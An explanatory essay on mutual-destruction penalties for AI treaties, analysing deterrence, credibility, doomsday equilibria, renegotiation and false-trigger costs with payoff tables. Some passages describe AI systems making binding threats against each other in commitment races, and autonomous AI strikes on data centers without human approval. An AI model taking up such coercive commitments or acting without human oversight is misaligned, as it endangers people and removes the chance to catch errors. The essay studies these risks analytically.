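# Mutual-destruction penalties in AI agreements: deterrence and the risk of accidental triggering

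## What a mutual-destruction penalty is

A mutual-destruction penalty is a severe penalty, fixed in advance, that harms every party to an agreement if any one of them breaks it, including those who kept it. The best-known similar case is nuclear deterrence between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which each side could expect that attacking the other would destroy both. Researchers have recently proposed similar arrangements for AI, where states and companies may want to make promises with no obvious means of enforcement.

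Two rival states might agree to limit how much computing power either may use to train an AI model. Because neither trusts the other, they link their data centers so that if monitoring equipment registers a forbidden training run in one country, the chips in both countries stop working. Under this mutual-destruction penalty, the state that complied loses its AI industry along with the state that cheated. The event that sets off the penalty, here a reading on the monitoring equipment, is called the trigger. A false trigger occurs if the equipment mistakes a permitted run for a forbidden one, and both states then lose their data centers although neither broke the agreement.

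The closest real proposal is *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explains the enforcement in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. American chips would need a code from China to keep running, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. As a cruder backup, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each country could seize the other's data centers without firing missiles at its rival's home territory.

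Besides deterrence, Kokotajlo's reason for this is that computing power accumulates while a deal lasts. If the deal collapsed after a few years, the race would restart with far more of it, and work that once took a year might take a month. Destroying the new data centers would put both sides roughly back where they began. Plan A differs from the simple case in that a government has to choose to withhold the code.

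### Why a bare promise unravels

Each cell in the table lists an outcome's value to state A, then its value to state B. Higher values are better.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Cheating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

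*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses classic games to study AI safety risks, includes a version about autonomous weapons. A defense minister is negotiating limits with a rival state. If both sides accept them, each keeps a "solid but not dominant position"; racing ahead while the rival holds back is the minister's best outcome; if both race, both pour money into a dangerous arms race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets to the same place with a formula. Each side's security U is its own AI capability m minus the rival's capability, weighted by a positive number ψ for the intensity of the rivalry:

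U_A = m_A − ψ·m_B

Safety work slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses alone to do it holds back its own capability, m_A, while its rival's, m_B, keeps rising, so its security falls. Each state therefore does as little safety work as it can get away with, even though both would be better off if neither cut back.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that more talking would not help, because both players already know everything in the table. The players lack a way to bind themselves.

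*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) disputes that an AI race has these payoffs. It argues that no state would gain from building superintelligence if it had even limited trust that the others were holding off. The 5 would then fall below 3, and a mutual-destruction penalty would add a risk of accident for almost no benefit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, are also fairly hopeful. They model two blocs that value winning the race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and they give whoever cheats first a 75% chance of winning. By their calculations, a perceived 10% risk of catastrophe is then enough to keep both sides in the agreement.

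The margin looks thin, though. If losing the race is worth zero, a 75% chance of 1.5 is worth 1.125, compared with 1 for staying put. Subtracting a tenth for the risk of catastrophe leaves about 1.01, so the harm of the catastrophe itself has to make racing the worse choice. A government that thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or wants victory badly enough, is back to the 5 in the table.

### Other ways to answer a breach

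The obvious remedy is to fine only the side that cheats. Any fine above 2 would make complying the better choice whatever the other side did, and the compliant side would lose nothing. A false alarm would hurt one party instead of two.

Such a penalty is hard to enforce. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a breach might bring sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council, but assumes that these material pressures would constrain great powers only slightly and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty that also relies on targeted measures, including inspections of permitted training and export controls on AI chips for states that do not join. The paper concedes that the effectiveness of these measures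 is hard to predict.

Sabotage targets the forbidden project rather than the parties. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A successful saboteur stops the rival's project and keeps its own data centers, unless the rival retaliates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes such a regime from a coordinated "Off Switch" and lists how states might move from sabotage threats to the switch as an open research question.

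Often the only sanction for breaking an agreement is that it ends. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements in which a secure processor on each AI chip lets states prove to each other what their chips have been doing. If one state stops complying, the others retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply too, and every state's payoff drops to 1. The states that had complied lose the benefits of the agreement but are no worse off than if nobody had signed.

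Under a mutual-destruction penalty, a breach that sets off the trigger leaves each party with −L, where L is the size of the loss. If L is 10, the cheat ends up with −10 instead of 5, and the partner who did nothing wrong also gets −10.

That is a lot of harm to add, and with these numbers a milder response could be enough. An instant and certain return to no agreement would already deter cheating, since 1 is less than 3. The larger loss is useful only when a cheat has a fair chance of escaping detection or of building a lead before anyone responds. The penalty also gives a state no reason to comply if it is convinced that its rival will cheat and set off the trigger, because it then expects minus L whatever it does.

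### Credibility and commitment devices

A threat is credible to the extent that others believe it would be carried out. A threat to ruin oneself is hard to make credible because, once the rival has cheated, the compliant state has better options than carrying it out. It can accept the cheating and get 0, start racing too and get 1, or carry out the penalty and get minus L.

In its critique *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organization broadly sympathetic to the plan, considers the choice China would face if the United States cheated. China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. Destruction would immediately hurt Chinese citizens and companies, and it would not help China win the race, because the United States could copy its models and methods elsewhere before its data centers were destroyed. An American government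 that expected China to back off would therefore have little reason to fear the penalty.

The usual answer is a commitment device, which binds a party in advance to an action it might later prefer to avoid. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change the incentives for an action, from "hard" ones, which remove the action altogether, as when an invading general burns the army's boats so that it cannot retreat. A fully automatic mutual-destruction penalty is a soft device for the party tempted to cheat, which can still cheat but would be punished, and a hard device for the party that would have to punish, which can no longer choose to hold back.

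Chips could also prevent a breach, leaving nothing to punish. Aarne and Petrie discuss processors that block the training of any model above a set size unless it passes safety checks. They worry that one state might secretly find a way around the rules and become the only one not bound by them.

Commitment devices also differ in whose consent they need. One party can set up a unilateral device alone, for instance by taking a step that is hard to reverse. A multilateral device, such as a contract, needs the agreement of all parties.

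Commitments also differ in whether they depend on what others do. If A commits unconditionally to comply, B gets 3 by complying and 5 by breaching, so B breaches. If A can bind itself to comply if and only if B does, B gets 3 by complying and only 1 by breaching, which removes the dilemma. A mutual-destruction penalty is conditional because it is meant to take effect only if there is a breach. It is normally multilateral as well, because each state must give the other some control over its data centers. Two states could get the same effect separately if each set its own chips to shut down on proof of any breach. Dafoe and colleagues give a peaceful example of separate pledges that work together, a compact in which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same.

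### Fail-safe and fail-deadly designs

Any such device can break, and its designers have to decide what happens then. A fail-safe design falls back to a harmless state. The air brakes on a train, for example, clamp on when the hose loses pressure. A fail-deadly design carries out the harmful action when control is lost. Military planners have sometimes wanted this, because an enemy might otherwise escape retaliation by destroying the chain of command. The standard example is Perimeter, the Soviet and now Russian system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation if an attack destroys the leadership.

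Whether a mutual-destruction penalty is fail-safe or fail-deadly depends on the harm one has in mind. In Plan A, a chip runs only while it receives encrypted "continue" messages from the rival, and shuts down if they stop. That is fail-safe for someone worried about runaway AI training, but fail-deadly for someone worried about an economy that runs on those chips, because a cut cable or a lost key does the same damage as a decision to punish. Engineers could instead make the chips stop only when they receive an order. A cut cable would then not shut them down, but a cheat could escape the penalty by blocking the order.

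### Four features for comparing penalties

*Severity* is the size of L. Kokotajlo wants the loss to be large enough that no government would inflict it lightly, but well short of a world war. Keeping the loss within that range may be hard. Forethought argues that destroying data centers achieves little if the chip factories and robots survive to rebuild them, and that by the later years of Plan A, destroying those too would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

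*Automaticity* is the degree to which the penalty follows the trigger without human judgment. Plan A leaves the decision to governments. Forethought, worried that governments would hesitate, floats the idea of AI systems that bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. A human veto falls between the two, but it may protect less than it seems to. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recounts how an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane during the 2003 Iraq war, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. The paper also notes that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, so making the threat more believable can remove the last chance to catch a mistake.

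*Reliability of the trigger* depends on two rates. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the trigger fires when a party has cheated, and the false-alarm rate, e, is the chance that it fires when everyone has complied. Both look hard to get right for AI. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post on the scenario, gives the forecasters' estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, so a trigger attached to known data centers would miss whatever happened on the other 1.5%. A critical essay titled *AI 2040* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of a dangerous AI breakthrough would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. Forethought also warns that if detection takes several days, the cheating party may already have finished.

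*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the harm after a mistake. A chip that stopped because it didn't receive a code could presumably restart once the code arrived. Plan A's backup would be harder to reverse, because Kokotajlo expects the staff of a data center facing seizure to destroy their own processors. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and replacing a destroyed one would also require new chips.

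Penalties like this could back promises in three settings. States could stake their national AI industries on a treaty, since no court can be relied on to make a great power pay a fine. AI companies could jointly promise to hold back a class of model and agree that if one of them breaks the promise, they all lose something they value, such as permission to go on training. AI agents that trade or negotiate on people's behalf could write the penalty into a protocol. They might use a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that can destroy every party's deposit without a court or a bank.

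## When a threat that also harms the threatener is believable

The payoff table gave the two states no way to respond to cheating, so suppose we add one. If exactly one state cheats, the other finds out and makes a last move. It can accept the cheating, which leaves it with 0 and the cheat with 5, or destroy both sides, which leaves each with −100. Joining the race would not help, because by then the victim cannot close the cheat's lead. The states still get 3 each if both comply and 1 each if both cheat.

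### The threat in the victim's hands

Suppose each state plans to comply, but to destroy both sides if the other cheats. Both then comply and get 3. If A alone changes its plan and cheats, B destroys both sides and A gets −100. Neither state can gain by changing its plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium, and in theory the threat solves the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The weakness in the plan is that B never has to carry out its threat as long as A complies, so the Nash test doesn't check whether B would. Once A has cheated, B must choose between 0 and −100, and it prefers 0. Wolitzky (2024), in *Equilibrium Refinements*, a set of MIT lecture slides, notes that games played in stages often have many Nash equilibria, many of which depend on threats that are not credible. A stricter test is whether each party would still want to follow its plan at every point the game could reach, including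 points it won't reach if everyone follows the plan. Plans that pass form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, where a subgame is whatever remains of the game from a given point.

Working backwards from the last move gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium. At that move the victim accepts being cheated, because it prefers 0 to −100. Both states know this from the start, so each expects to get 5 if it alone cheats. This restores the original dilemma, in which both cheat and get 1. Increasing the loss to −1,000 would not make the threat believable, because the victim would have even more reason to accept 0.

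Nuclear strategists faced the same difficulty. In *Prisoners of Reason*, a critical history of game theory in politics, Amadae (2015) describes mutual assured destruction as a promise to destroy the other nation after deterrence has failed, when doing so can no longer achieve anything.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the idea of subgame perfection in 1965 but later decided that it was too weak a test. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he admitted that the word "perfect" had been premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one, now called trembling-hand perfection. It assumes that every player has a vanishingly small chance of making any move by mistake, as if a hand had slipped. A plan meets this standard only if it is still the best reply when such mistakes are possible.

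Suppose A means to comply but cheats by mistake with a small chance ε. B can plan to accept a breach or to destroy both sides:

Plan to accept: 3(1 − ε) + 0·ε

Plan to destroy: 3(1 − ε) − 100·ε

Planning to destroy is worse for B by 100ε, however small ε is. If A slips once in a thousand times, B expects 2.997 by accepting and 2.897 by destroying. The plan therefore fails Selten's test for the same reason it failed subgame perfection. If A slips, B has to choose between 0 and −100.

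B's choice doesn't depend on whether B thinks the breach was an accident, because B moves last and prefers a payoff of 0 to −100 either way. Wolitzky's slides distinguish backward induction, which suits cases where a surprising move was a mistake, from forward induction, which treats the move as a deliberate attempt to influence what happens next. That distinction matters in many other games.

Mutual cheating passes both tests easily. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and at most 0 by complying, and a tiny chance that B deviates by mistake is too small to make complying better. Mutual cheating is therefore stable when the victim is free to choose whether to carry out the penalty, whereas mutual compliance depends on a threat the victim would not carry out.

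### Handing the threat to a machine

A machine could make the last move instead of the victim. It would monitor both states and fire on any breach, by one state or both, and nobody could stop it.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | −100, −100 |
| A cheats | −100, −100 | −100, −100 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and −100 by cheating. Each state would do strictly worse by changing its plan alone, so mutual compliance is a strict equilibrium. Wolitzky explains that every strict equilibrium is also trembling-hand perfect. A strict equilibrium survives every pattern of sufficiently rare mistakes, while Selten's test requires only that it survive some pattern.

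Mutual cheating is still a Nash equilibrium, since a state certain that its rival will cheat has no reason to comply. But suppose there is a chance ε that B complies by mistake. A then expects 3ε − 100(1 − ε) from complying and −100 from cheating, so complying is better by 103ε, however small that chance is. Mutual cheating therefore fails the trembling-hand test. The machine has made mutual compliance the stable outcome in place of mutual cheating.

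An automatic threat can be credible even if it would harm both sides equally. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a series of university lectures, rejects the common argument that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the target more than the party making it. The other side must be able to see an automatic threat, and its owner must be unable to undo it. Slantchev's example is the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device but does not tell the Americans. The table above assumes that both states know about the machine and believe that it works. A state that doesn't know about it, or suspects a hidden off switch, will choose as it would have without the machine.

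"Any breach" is also hard to define. Slantchev describes how a rival can wear down a threat with salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to set it off. In the lecture's hypothetical case, the Soviet Union sends military advisers to East Germany, then tanks to train the East Germans, then a division to keep the peace, and it is never clear that an invasion has begun. A machine needs the threshold for a breach set in advance. If the threshold is generous, a state can approach it and gain a lead without crossing it, but if it is tight, trivial infractions will set off the penalty.

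The proof has another limit, which matters more for AI agreements. Selten's test covers only mistakes by the players and assumes that the machine, as part of the rules, always works correctly. It checks which equilibria remain as the chance of a mistake shrinks towards zero, but real error rates don't shrink. If each state had a fixed 1% chance of breaching by accident, mutual compliance would still be an equilibrium, but each state could expect only about 0.95 from the agreement, less than the 1 it would get without one.

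### Doomsday equilibria

Many agreements involve more than two parties, and some of the parties might cheat together. Computer scientists have worked out a version of the threat that covers this. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2013), in *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games*, study games that may go on forever and in which each player has a goal that it either reaches or misses. A set of plans is a doomsday equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

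1. When everyone follows the plans, everyone reaches their goal.
2. For each player who follows its plan, whatever the others do, if that player misses its goal then all players miss theirs.

The paper's main example is the sale of a house. Alice would transfer the deed to Bob, who would then decide whether to pay. Bob would rather have both the house and the money, so he wouldn't pay. Alice foresees this and keeps the deed, so there is no sale.

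A second version of the protocol adds a step in which Alice confirms or cancels the exchange after Bob decides whether to pay, and a trusted third party enforces her choice. If Bob doesn't pay, Alice cancels and Bob loses the house. If Alice never sends the deed, Bob never sends the money. Neither can gain by cheating, so Alice sends the deed, Bob pays and Alice confirms.

The "doomsday" in this protocol is a cancelled house sale. Alice's threat to cancel if Bob hasn't paid is believable without any machine, because she would otherwise lose her house for nothing. The same holds for the two states if a victim can undo a breach and put both sides back to 1. The victim would choose 1 over 0, and since a certain return to 1 is enough to deter cheating, compliance would be subgame perfect. The mathematics of doomsday equilibria therefore supports any penalty that stops everyone from reaching their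 goals, with no special support for catastrophic ones, and threats of mild penalties are easier to believe.

Another of the paper's examples is closer to war. Three countries are at peace, and each wants to stay safe. If one attacks another, the victim can punish both other countries, including the one that attacked nobody. Fear of this keeps all three peaceful. Punishing them cannot restore the victim's safety, but the framework assumes that players harm others as much as they can without giving up their own goals, and a victim that has already missed its goal has nothing left to lose. A state choosing between payoffs of 0 and −100 does have something left to lose, but the model cannot represent this difference because it treats goals as only reached or missed. A doomsday equilibrium therefore shows that a sufficient punishment exists, but doesn't show whether a real victim would inflict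 it.

The protection against coalitions improves on the Nash test, which considers only one player changing its plan at a time. Two members of a three-state treaty might agree to run a secret joint project that neither would try alone. The second condition covers anything the other players might do together, so if a coalition makes even one outsider miss its goal, the coalition's members miss theirs too. Coalitions whose cheating harms nobody face no penalty.

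Chatterjee and colleagues also consider players who cannot see everything. In one example, three players share information, and Player 1 cannot tell which of the other two sent it. If Player 2 quietly stops sending and Player 3 sends the information instead, Player 1 notices nothing and loses nothing, so the equilibrium survives. Hidden cheating is tolerable only if it does not harm the players who fail to detect it. A secret training run that looks like compliance from outside and gives one state a decisive lead would violate that condition.

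An algorithm can check whether a game has a doomsday equilibrium by first working out, for each player, the situations from which that player could still retaliate. It then looks for a course of play that satisfies everyone's goal and keeps every player able to retaliate at least until all the goals are secure. Under a treaty, then, each party has to keep its power to retaliate for as long as the others could still hurt it, and a timetable under which one side disarms first could fail halfway through.

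How hard the check is depends on the players' goals and on what they can see. If everyone sees everything and each player wants to reach some state, such as a completed sale, the time needed grows only as a polynomial in the size of the game, so a computer can handle large cases. If each player instead wants to avoid some state forever, such as being attacked, the problem is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody has found a fast general method. If players see only part of the game, the check takes exponential time in the worst case for every kind of goal in the paper. AI treaties seem to belong in this last group, because countries hide a lot from one another. Even a slow method was progress, though, because no algorithm can settle the question in general for earlier kinds of equilibrium with several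 players and hidden information. Negotiators could use the method on a small, simplified model of a treaty.

### Renegotiation after a breach

Suppose the machine waits a day before it fires, and states A and B can switch it off if both agree. If A cheats and they do nothing during that day, each gets −100. If they switch the machine off, A gets 5 and B gets 0. Both prefer to switch it off, and A could even offer B a share of its gains. A state that foresees this agreement has little to fear from cheating.

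Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, made this objection to a whole class of threats, and B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently developed closely related ideas at the same time. Farrell and Maskin consider two players who repeatedly face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 3 and the victim gets −1. The textbook threat is that after any cheating, both players cheat forever. This is subgame perfect if the players care enough about the future, since a player who expects endless cheating can do no better than cheat as well. But after a single breach, both would gain by returning to cooperation, and if they expect to do that, the threat doesn't deter cheating.

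Farrell and Maskin therefore also require that there be no point in the plan at which both players would prefer to jump to what it prescribes at some other point. They call such a plan weakly renegotiation-proof, "weakly" because both players might still prefer an entirely different plan.

Cooperation can survive this requirement if the punishment rewards the victim. After a breach, the cheater has to cooperate for one round while the victim cheats. The victim gets 3 and the cheater gets −1, and then both go back to cooperating. The victim earns more during this penance than from cooperation, so it has no reason to let the cheater off. The cheater gained 1 from the breach and now gives up 3, so a single round is enough if each player values the next round at more than a third of the present one. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a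 mistake in the original proof of the general theorem and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions, but the penance example can be checked without the theorem.

A mutual-destruction penalty is among the hardest threats to believe, because it is designed to harm the victim of the breach as well as the violator. Its supporters have to reply that nobody will be able to call it off, either because the machine has no off switch or because it fires too quickly for anyone to negotiate. Either feature would make the threat believable in theory, but it would also remove the time in which the two states might discover that there was no breach. Plan A's chip codes have the opposite problem of being too easy to restore. Two governments that had stopped sending each other codes could start again the next morning, and both would want to.

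It is less certain that the parties would reach a deal. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* points out that the early theories don't explore the basic question of what happens when one player rejects the other's proposal. B might refuse A's offer because it expects A to cheat again, or the two might still be arguing over compensation when the day runs out. A penalty the parties could call off therefore keeps some deterrent effect, though that effect depends on negotiations going badly.

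### Unfair terms

The machine enforces whatever terms its builders give it. Terms worth 4 to A and 1.1 to B would hold just as firmly as an even split, because B still prefers 1.1 to −100. B can refuse to sign anything worth less than the 1 it gets with no agreement. But once B has signed, it will keep complying even if circumstances change and the agreement becomes worth −50 to it, since −50 is still better than −100.

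Doomsday equilibria have the same defect. In another example from Chatterjee and colleagues, three players take turns choosing whether to share information that the others need. The plan in which everyone shares is a doomsday equilibrium, but so is a plan in which Player 1 never shares and Players 2 and 3 always do, with both stopping for good if anyone departs from the pattern. Player 1 benefits without contributing, and the threat of losing the shared information keeps Players 2 and 3 from stopping.

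According to the folk theorem for repeated games, if players are patient enough, threats can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could force that player down to. The theorem gives no reason to expect that the players will settle on a fair outcome.

Renegotiation offers some protection against lopsided terms. Farrell and Maskin apply their requirement to two firms that collude to keep profits high. If the firms compete by setting prices, each must receive almost a third of the joint profit for the agreement to be renegotiation-proof. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, a little over a ninth is enough. A firm punishing its partner must earn at least as much as it did under the agreement, and a firm that already takes nearly all the profit cannot earn that much while punishing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, even very lopsided terms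 meet the requirement. Where the protection does exist, a penalty that nobody can call off removes it. Anyone who makes a penalty irrevocable to stop the parties from bargaining after a breach therefore has more reason to worry about the terms it will enforce.

### Races to commit first

If a binding threat can secure favorable terms, each party has a reason to bind itself before the other does. Slantchev works through a crisis in which two sides choose whether to escalate. Each gets −5 if both escalate and 0 if neither does. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. When neither side can commit in advance, Slantchev considers the most reasonable prediction to be that each escalates with a probability of one in five, which gives each an expected payoff of −0.2. But if one side first makes it impossible for itself to back down, the other can choose only between −1 and −5, so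 it gives way and the first side gets 1.

Either side can gain 1.2 by binding itself first. If each binds itself before seeing what the other has done, both get −5.

Slantchev's historical example is July 1914. Russia wanted to mobilize part of its army to threaten Austria-Hungary, but its railway schedules made it impossible to expand a partial mobilization into a full one. A partial mobilization would therefore have left it exposed to Germany, so it ordered a full one. Germany's plans for a war with Russia began with an attack on France, and that required a surprise attack on Belgium within two days of the start of German mobilization. Each country found it very hard to stop mobilizing once it had begun, and dangerous to wait while others mobilized. How far these schedules caused the war is open to dispute, but they left the governments very little time to turn back.

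Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on Plan A, applied the idea to AI in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in. Each therefore does better by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. AI systems might be especially prone to this because an AI that can alter its own code can bind itself in ways that people can't.

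In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punish bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose A and B are dividing the gains from a deal. B can have 10 as long as A takes no more than 5, and each unit A takes beyond that reduces B's share by two. The Nash solution picks the split with the largest product, which is 5 for A and 10 for B. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got, which comes to about 6.7 each. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, A demands 6.7 and B demands 10. No division meets both demands, so each sees the other as a bully and carries out its punishment.

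One obvious objection is that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early is also pressure to commit before thinking it through. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent AI could escape the race by refusing to model its rival until it had made its own commitment. This resembles a tactic in Slantchev's lectures, where a party avoids a threat by making itself unavailable to hear it, as people do when they screen phone calls. Within four days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the post's argument. That left a narrower hope that the parties can keep a slight clash between their commitments from growing into a disaster.

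A penalty that both sides adopt together avoids the simplest form of the race, because they switch the machine on at the same moment and it treats them alike, so neither gains by being first. The race can still happen earlier, during the negotiations, if one side publicly commits to rejecting any terms but its own.

### Schelling's commitments and Zagare and Kilgour's credible threats

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape nuclear deterrence theory in the 1960s, accepted that a rational victim might not want to retaliate and looked for ways to make it retaliate anyway. The most extreme is to automate retaliation fully. A government can also delegate the decision to someone who would hesitate less. Slantchev mentions that France considered handing control of its nuclear weapons to the military, and that there were serious proposals to let West Germany control NATO weapons on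 its soil, since Germans would have had more reason than Americans to use them against an invasion. Another method is to change what the victim will want after an attack. The American troops in Western Europe were too few to stop the Red Army, but Schelling argued that so many of them would die if it attacked that no American government could stay out of the war.

*Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) argues that this tradition began with the wrong game. Many deterrence theorists modeled a nuclear crisis as Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A crash is the worst outcome for both, so in this model a rational leader facing a determined attacker would never resist. The theorists then needed special tactics to explain how deterrence could work.

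These tactics try to raise the rival's estimate of the chance that a state will stand firm. In Zagare and Kilgour's illustration, winning is worth 4, a peaceful compromise 3, giving way 2 and a crash 1. If a state thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will stand firm, it expects 2.8 from defiance and 2.6 from caution, so it defies. At 50% the two are equal, and above that caution is better. A leader who convinces the other side that defiance will more likely than not lead to a crash will therefore win. This advice is equally good for both leaders, which is how both end up crashing. Zagare and Kilgour also quote the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed in 1979 that these ideas had spread widely although there was "little evidence" for them.

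Their own theory starts from threats that a state would prefer to carry out. By that standard, a mutual-destruction penalty is worthless to a victim, who would get −100 by carrying it out and 0 by not doing so.

That verdict may be too harsh when the loss is very large. Let p be the probability A assigns to B carrying out the threat. Cheating is worth 5(1 − p) − 100p to A and complying is worth 3, so complying is better if p is above 2/105, or just under 2%. A can therefore be deterred by a small chance that B would retaliate, which B might do out of rage or because a general misunderstood an order. The subgame-perfection argument leaves this out because it assumes that A knows exactly what B would prefer. Zagare and Kilgour allow for such doubt in many of their models, so the disagreement is partly about whether a state should rely on its rival's uncertainty or build forces that it would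 be willing to use.

American policy moved towards nuclear forces that could be used to fight a war. A 1974 order called for more limited nuclear options. In 1980 President Jimmy Carter built on it with Presidential Directive 59, which committed the United States to being able to fight a prolonged nuclear war and come out ahead. Amadae traces the change partly to Carter's reputation for moral scruple, because nobody believed he would order the massive retaliation on which mutual assured destruction depended. Threats of smaller strikes with a military purpose seemed more believable. Amadae considers the change a mistake because no superpower can keep a lasting nuclear advantage over another, and the search for credible threats had led the United States to prepare for a war it could not win.

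A machine makes the threat believable without such preparations or a president whom others believe capable of mass killing. But Slantchev, who presents Schelling's tactics with some sympathy, does not recommend full automation. A warning system sensitive enough to catch a scattered attack will sometimes react to a stray satellite falling into the atmosphere, and with no human to intervene, that false alarm sets off the disaster.

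## How errors change the case for severe penalties

The last payoff table assumed a machine that fired on every breach and at no other time. Real monitoring equipment misses some breaches and reports some that never happened, so its detection rate, d, is below 100% and its false-alarm rate, e, is above zero. As before, each state gets 3 if both comply, a lone cheat gets 5, and each gets 1 without an agreement. If the penalty is triggered, each gets −L.

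### Two conditions

When both states comply, each can expect

Comply: 3(1 − e) − L·e = 3 − e(3 + L)

If A cheats while B complies, A keeps its 5 only when the trigger misses the breach:

Cheat: 5(1 − d) − L·d = 5 − d(5 + L)

The penalty deters A if complying is worth at least as much as cheating, which works out as

d(5 + L) − e(3 + L) ≥ 2

The 2 on the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, 5 minus 3. Each extra unit of loss raises the left-hand side by d − e, so a harsher penalty deters better only if d is greater than e, meaning that the trigger fires more often on states that cheat than on states that comply. If it fires equally often on both, a state faces the same risk of ruin whether or not it cheats, so it may as well cheat.

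The agreement must also be worth having. Complying has to bring each state more than the 1 it would get without an agreement:

3 − e(3 + L) > 1

With a loss of 100, e has to be below 2/103, or about 1.9%. A loss of 10 would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 15%, while a loss of 1,000 would require one below 0.2%. The detection rate does not appear in this condition because, if the penalty deters everyone, nobody cheats and every trigger is false.

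Suppose the equipment catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. A penalty that leaves each state with 2.78, slightly less than the 3 it gets from complying, is then enough to deter cheating, and a brief shutdown might be sufficient. If the designers instead chose a loss of 100, a state that cheated could expect −89.5, but the value of complying would drop from just under 3 to 1.97. The states would lose about half the benefit of the agreement to provide more deterrence than they needed.

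If forbidden training runs are easy to hide, the equipment might catch only 2% of them, with the same 1% rate of false alarms. L would then have to be 193 to deter cheating, and the value of complying would fall to 1.04, barely above the value of having no agreement. If the states had misjudged e and it were actually 1.1%, complying would be worth about 0.84. Both states would be better off without the agreement, and each would do better still by cheating on it.

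Missed breaches can also bring back mutual cheating, the bad outcome that the perfect machine removed. Suppose the penalty is a loss of 100 and the trigger has a 90% chance of firing, whether one state cheats or both do. If B is cheating, A expects −90 by complying and −89.9 by cheating too. Mutual cheating is therefore a strict equilibrium, so it passes the trembling-hand test again. Complying could still be the better reply if a second cheat made detection much more likely.

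### Why the trigger matters more than the severity

The smallest penalty that deters is the one at which complying and cheating are worth exactly the same. Solving the first condition for L at that point gives

3 + L = 2(1 − d) / (d − e)

Multiplying both sides by e gives the amount that false alarms take from each complying state:

Cost of errors = 2(1 − d) / (d/e − 1)

L cancels out, so the cost depends on the share of cheating the trigger catches and on the ratio d/e, which is how many times more likely the trigger is to fire when a party cheats than when both comply. The table applies the formula to several triggers.

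| Detection rate (d) | False-alarm rate (e) | What the smallest deterrent penalty leaves each state | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 2.78 | 2.998 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.96 | 2.98 |
| 10% | 1% | −17 | 2.80 |
| 4% | 1% | −61 | 2.36 |
| 2% | 1% | −193 | 1.04 |
| 2% | 0.1% | −100 | 2.90 |

Mutual destruction is useful only when detection is poor. At a 50% detection rate, the penalty has to leave each state with a payoff of 0.96, which is almost what it would have had with no agreement. So if monitoring catches a little more than half of all breaches, ending the agreement is a sufficient penalty, provided the breach is caught before the cheating state has secured its gain.

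The last two rows have the same poor detection rate. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% raises the value of complying from 1.04 to 2.90 and nearly halves the penalty needed. Raising the loss, L, lowers the value of complying. With the trigger in the fifth row, increasing L from 193 to 300 would push that value below zero.

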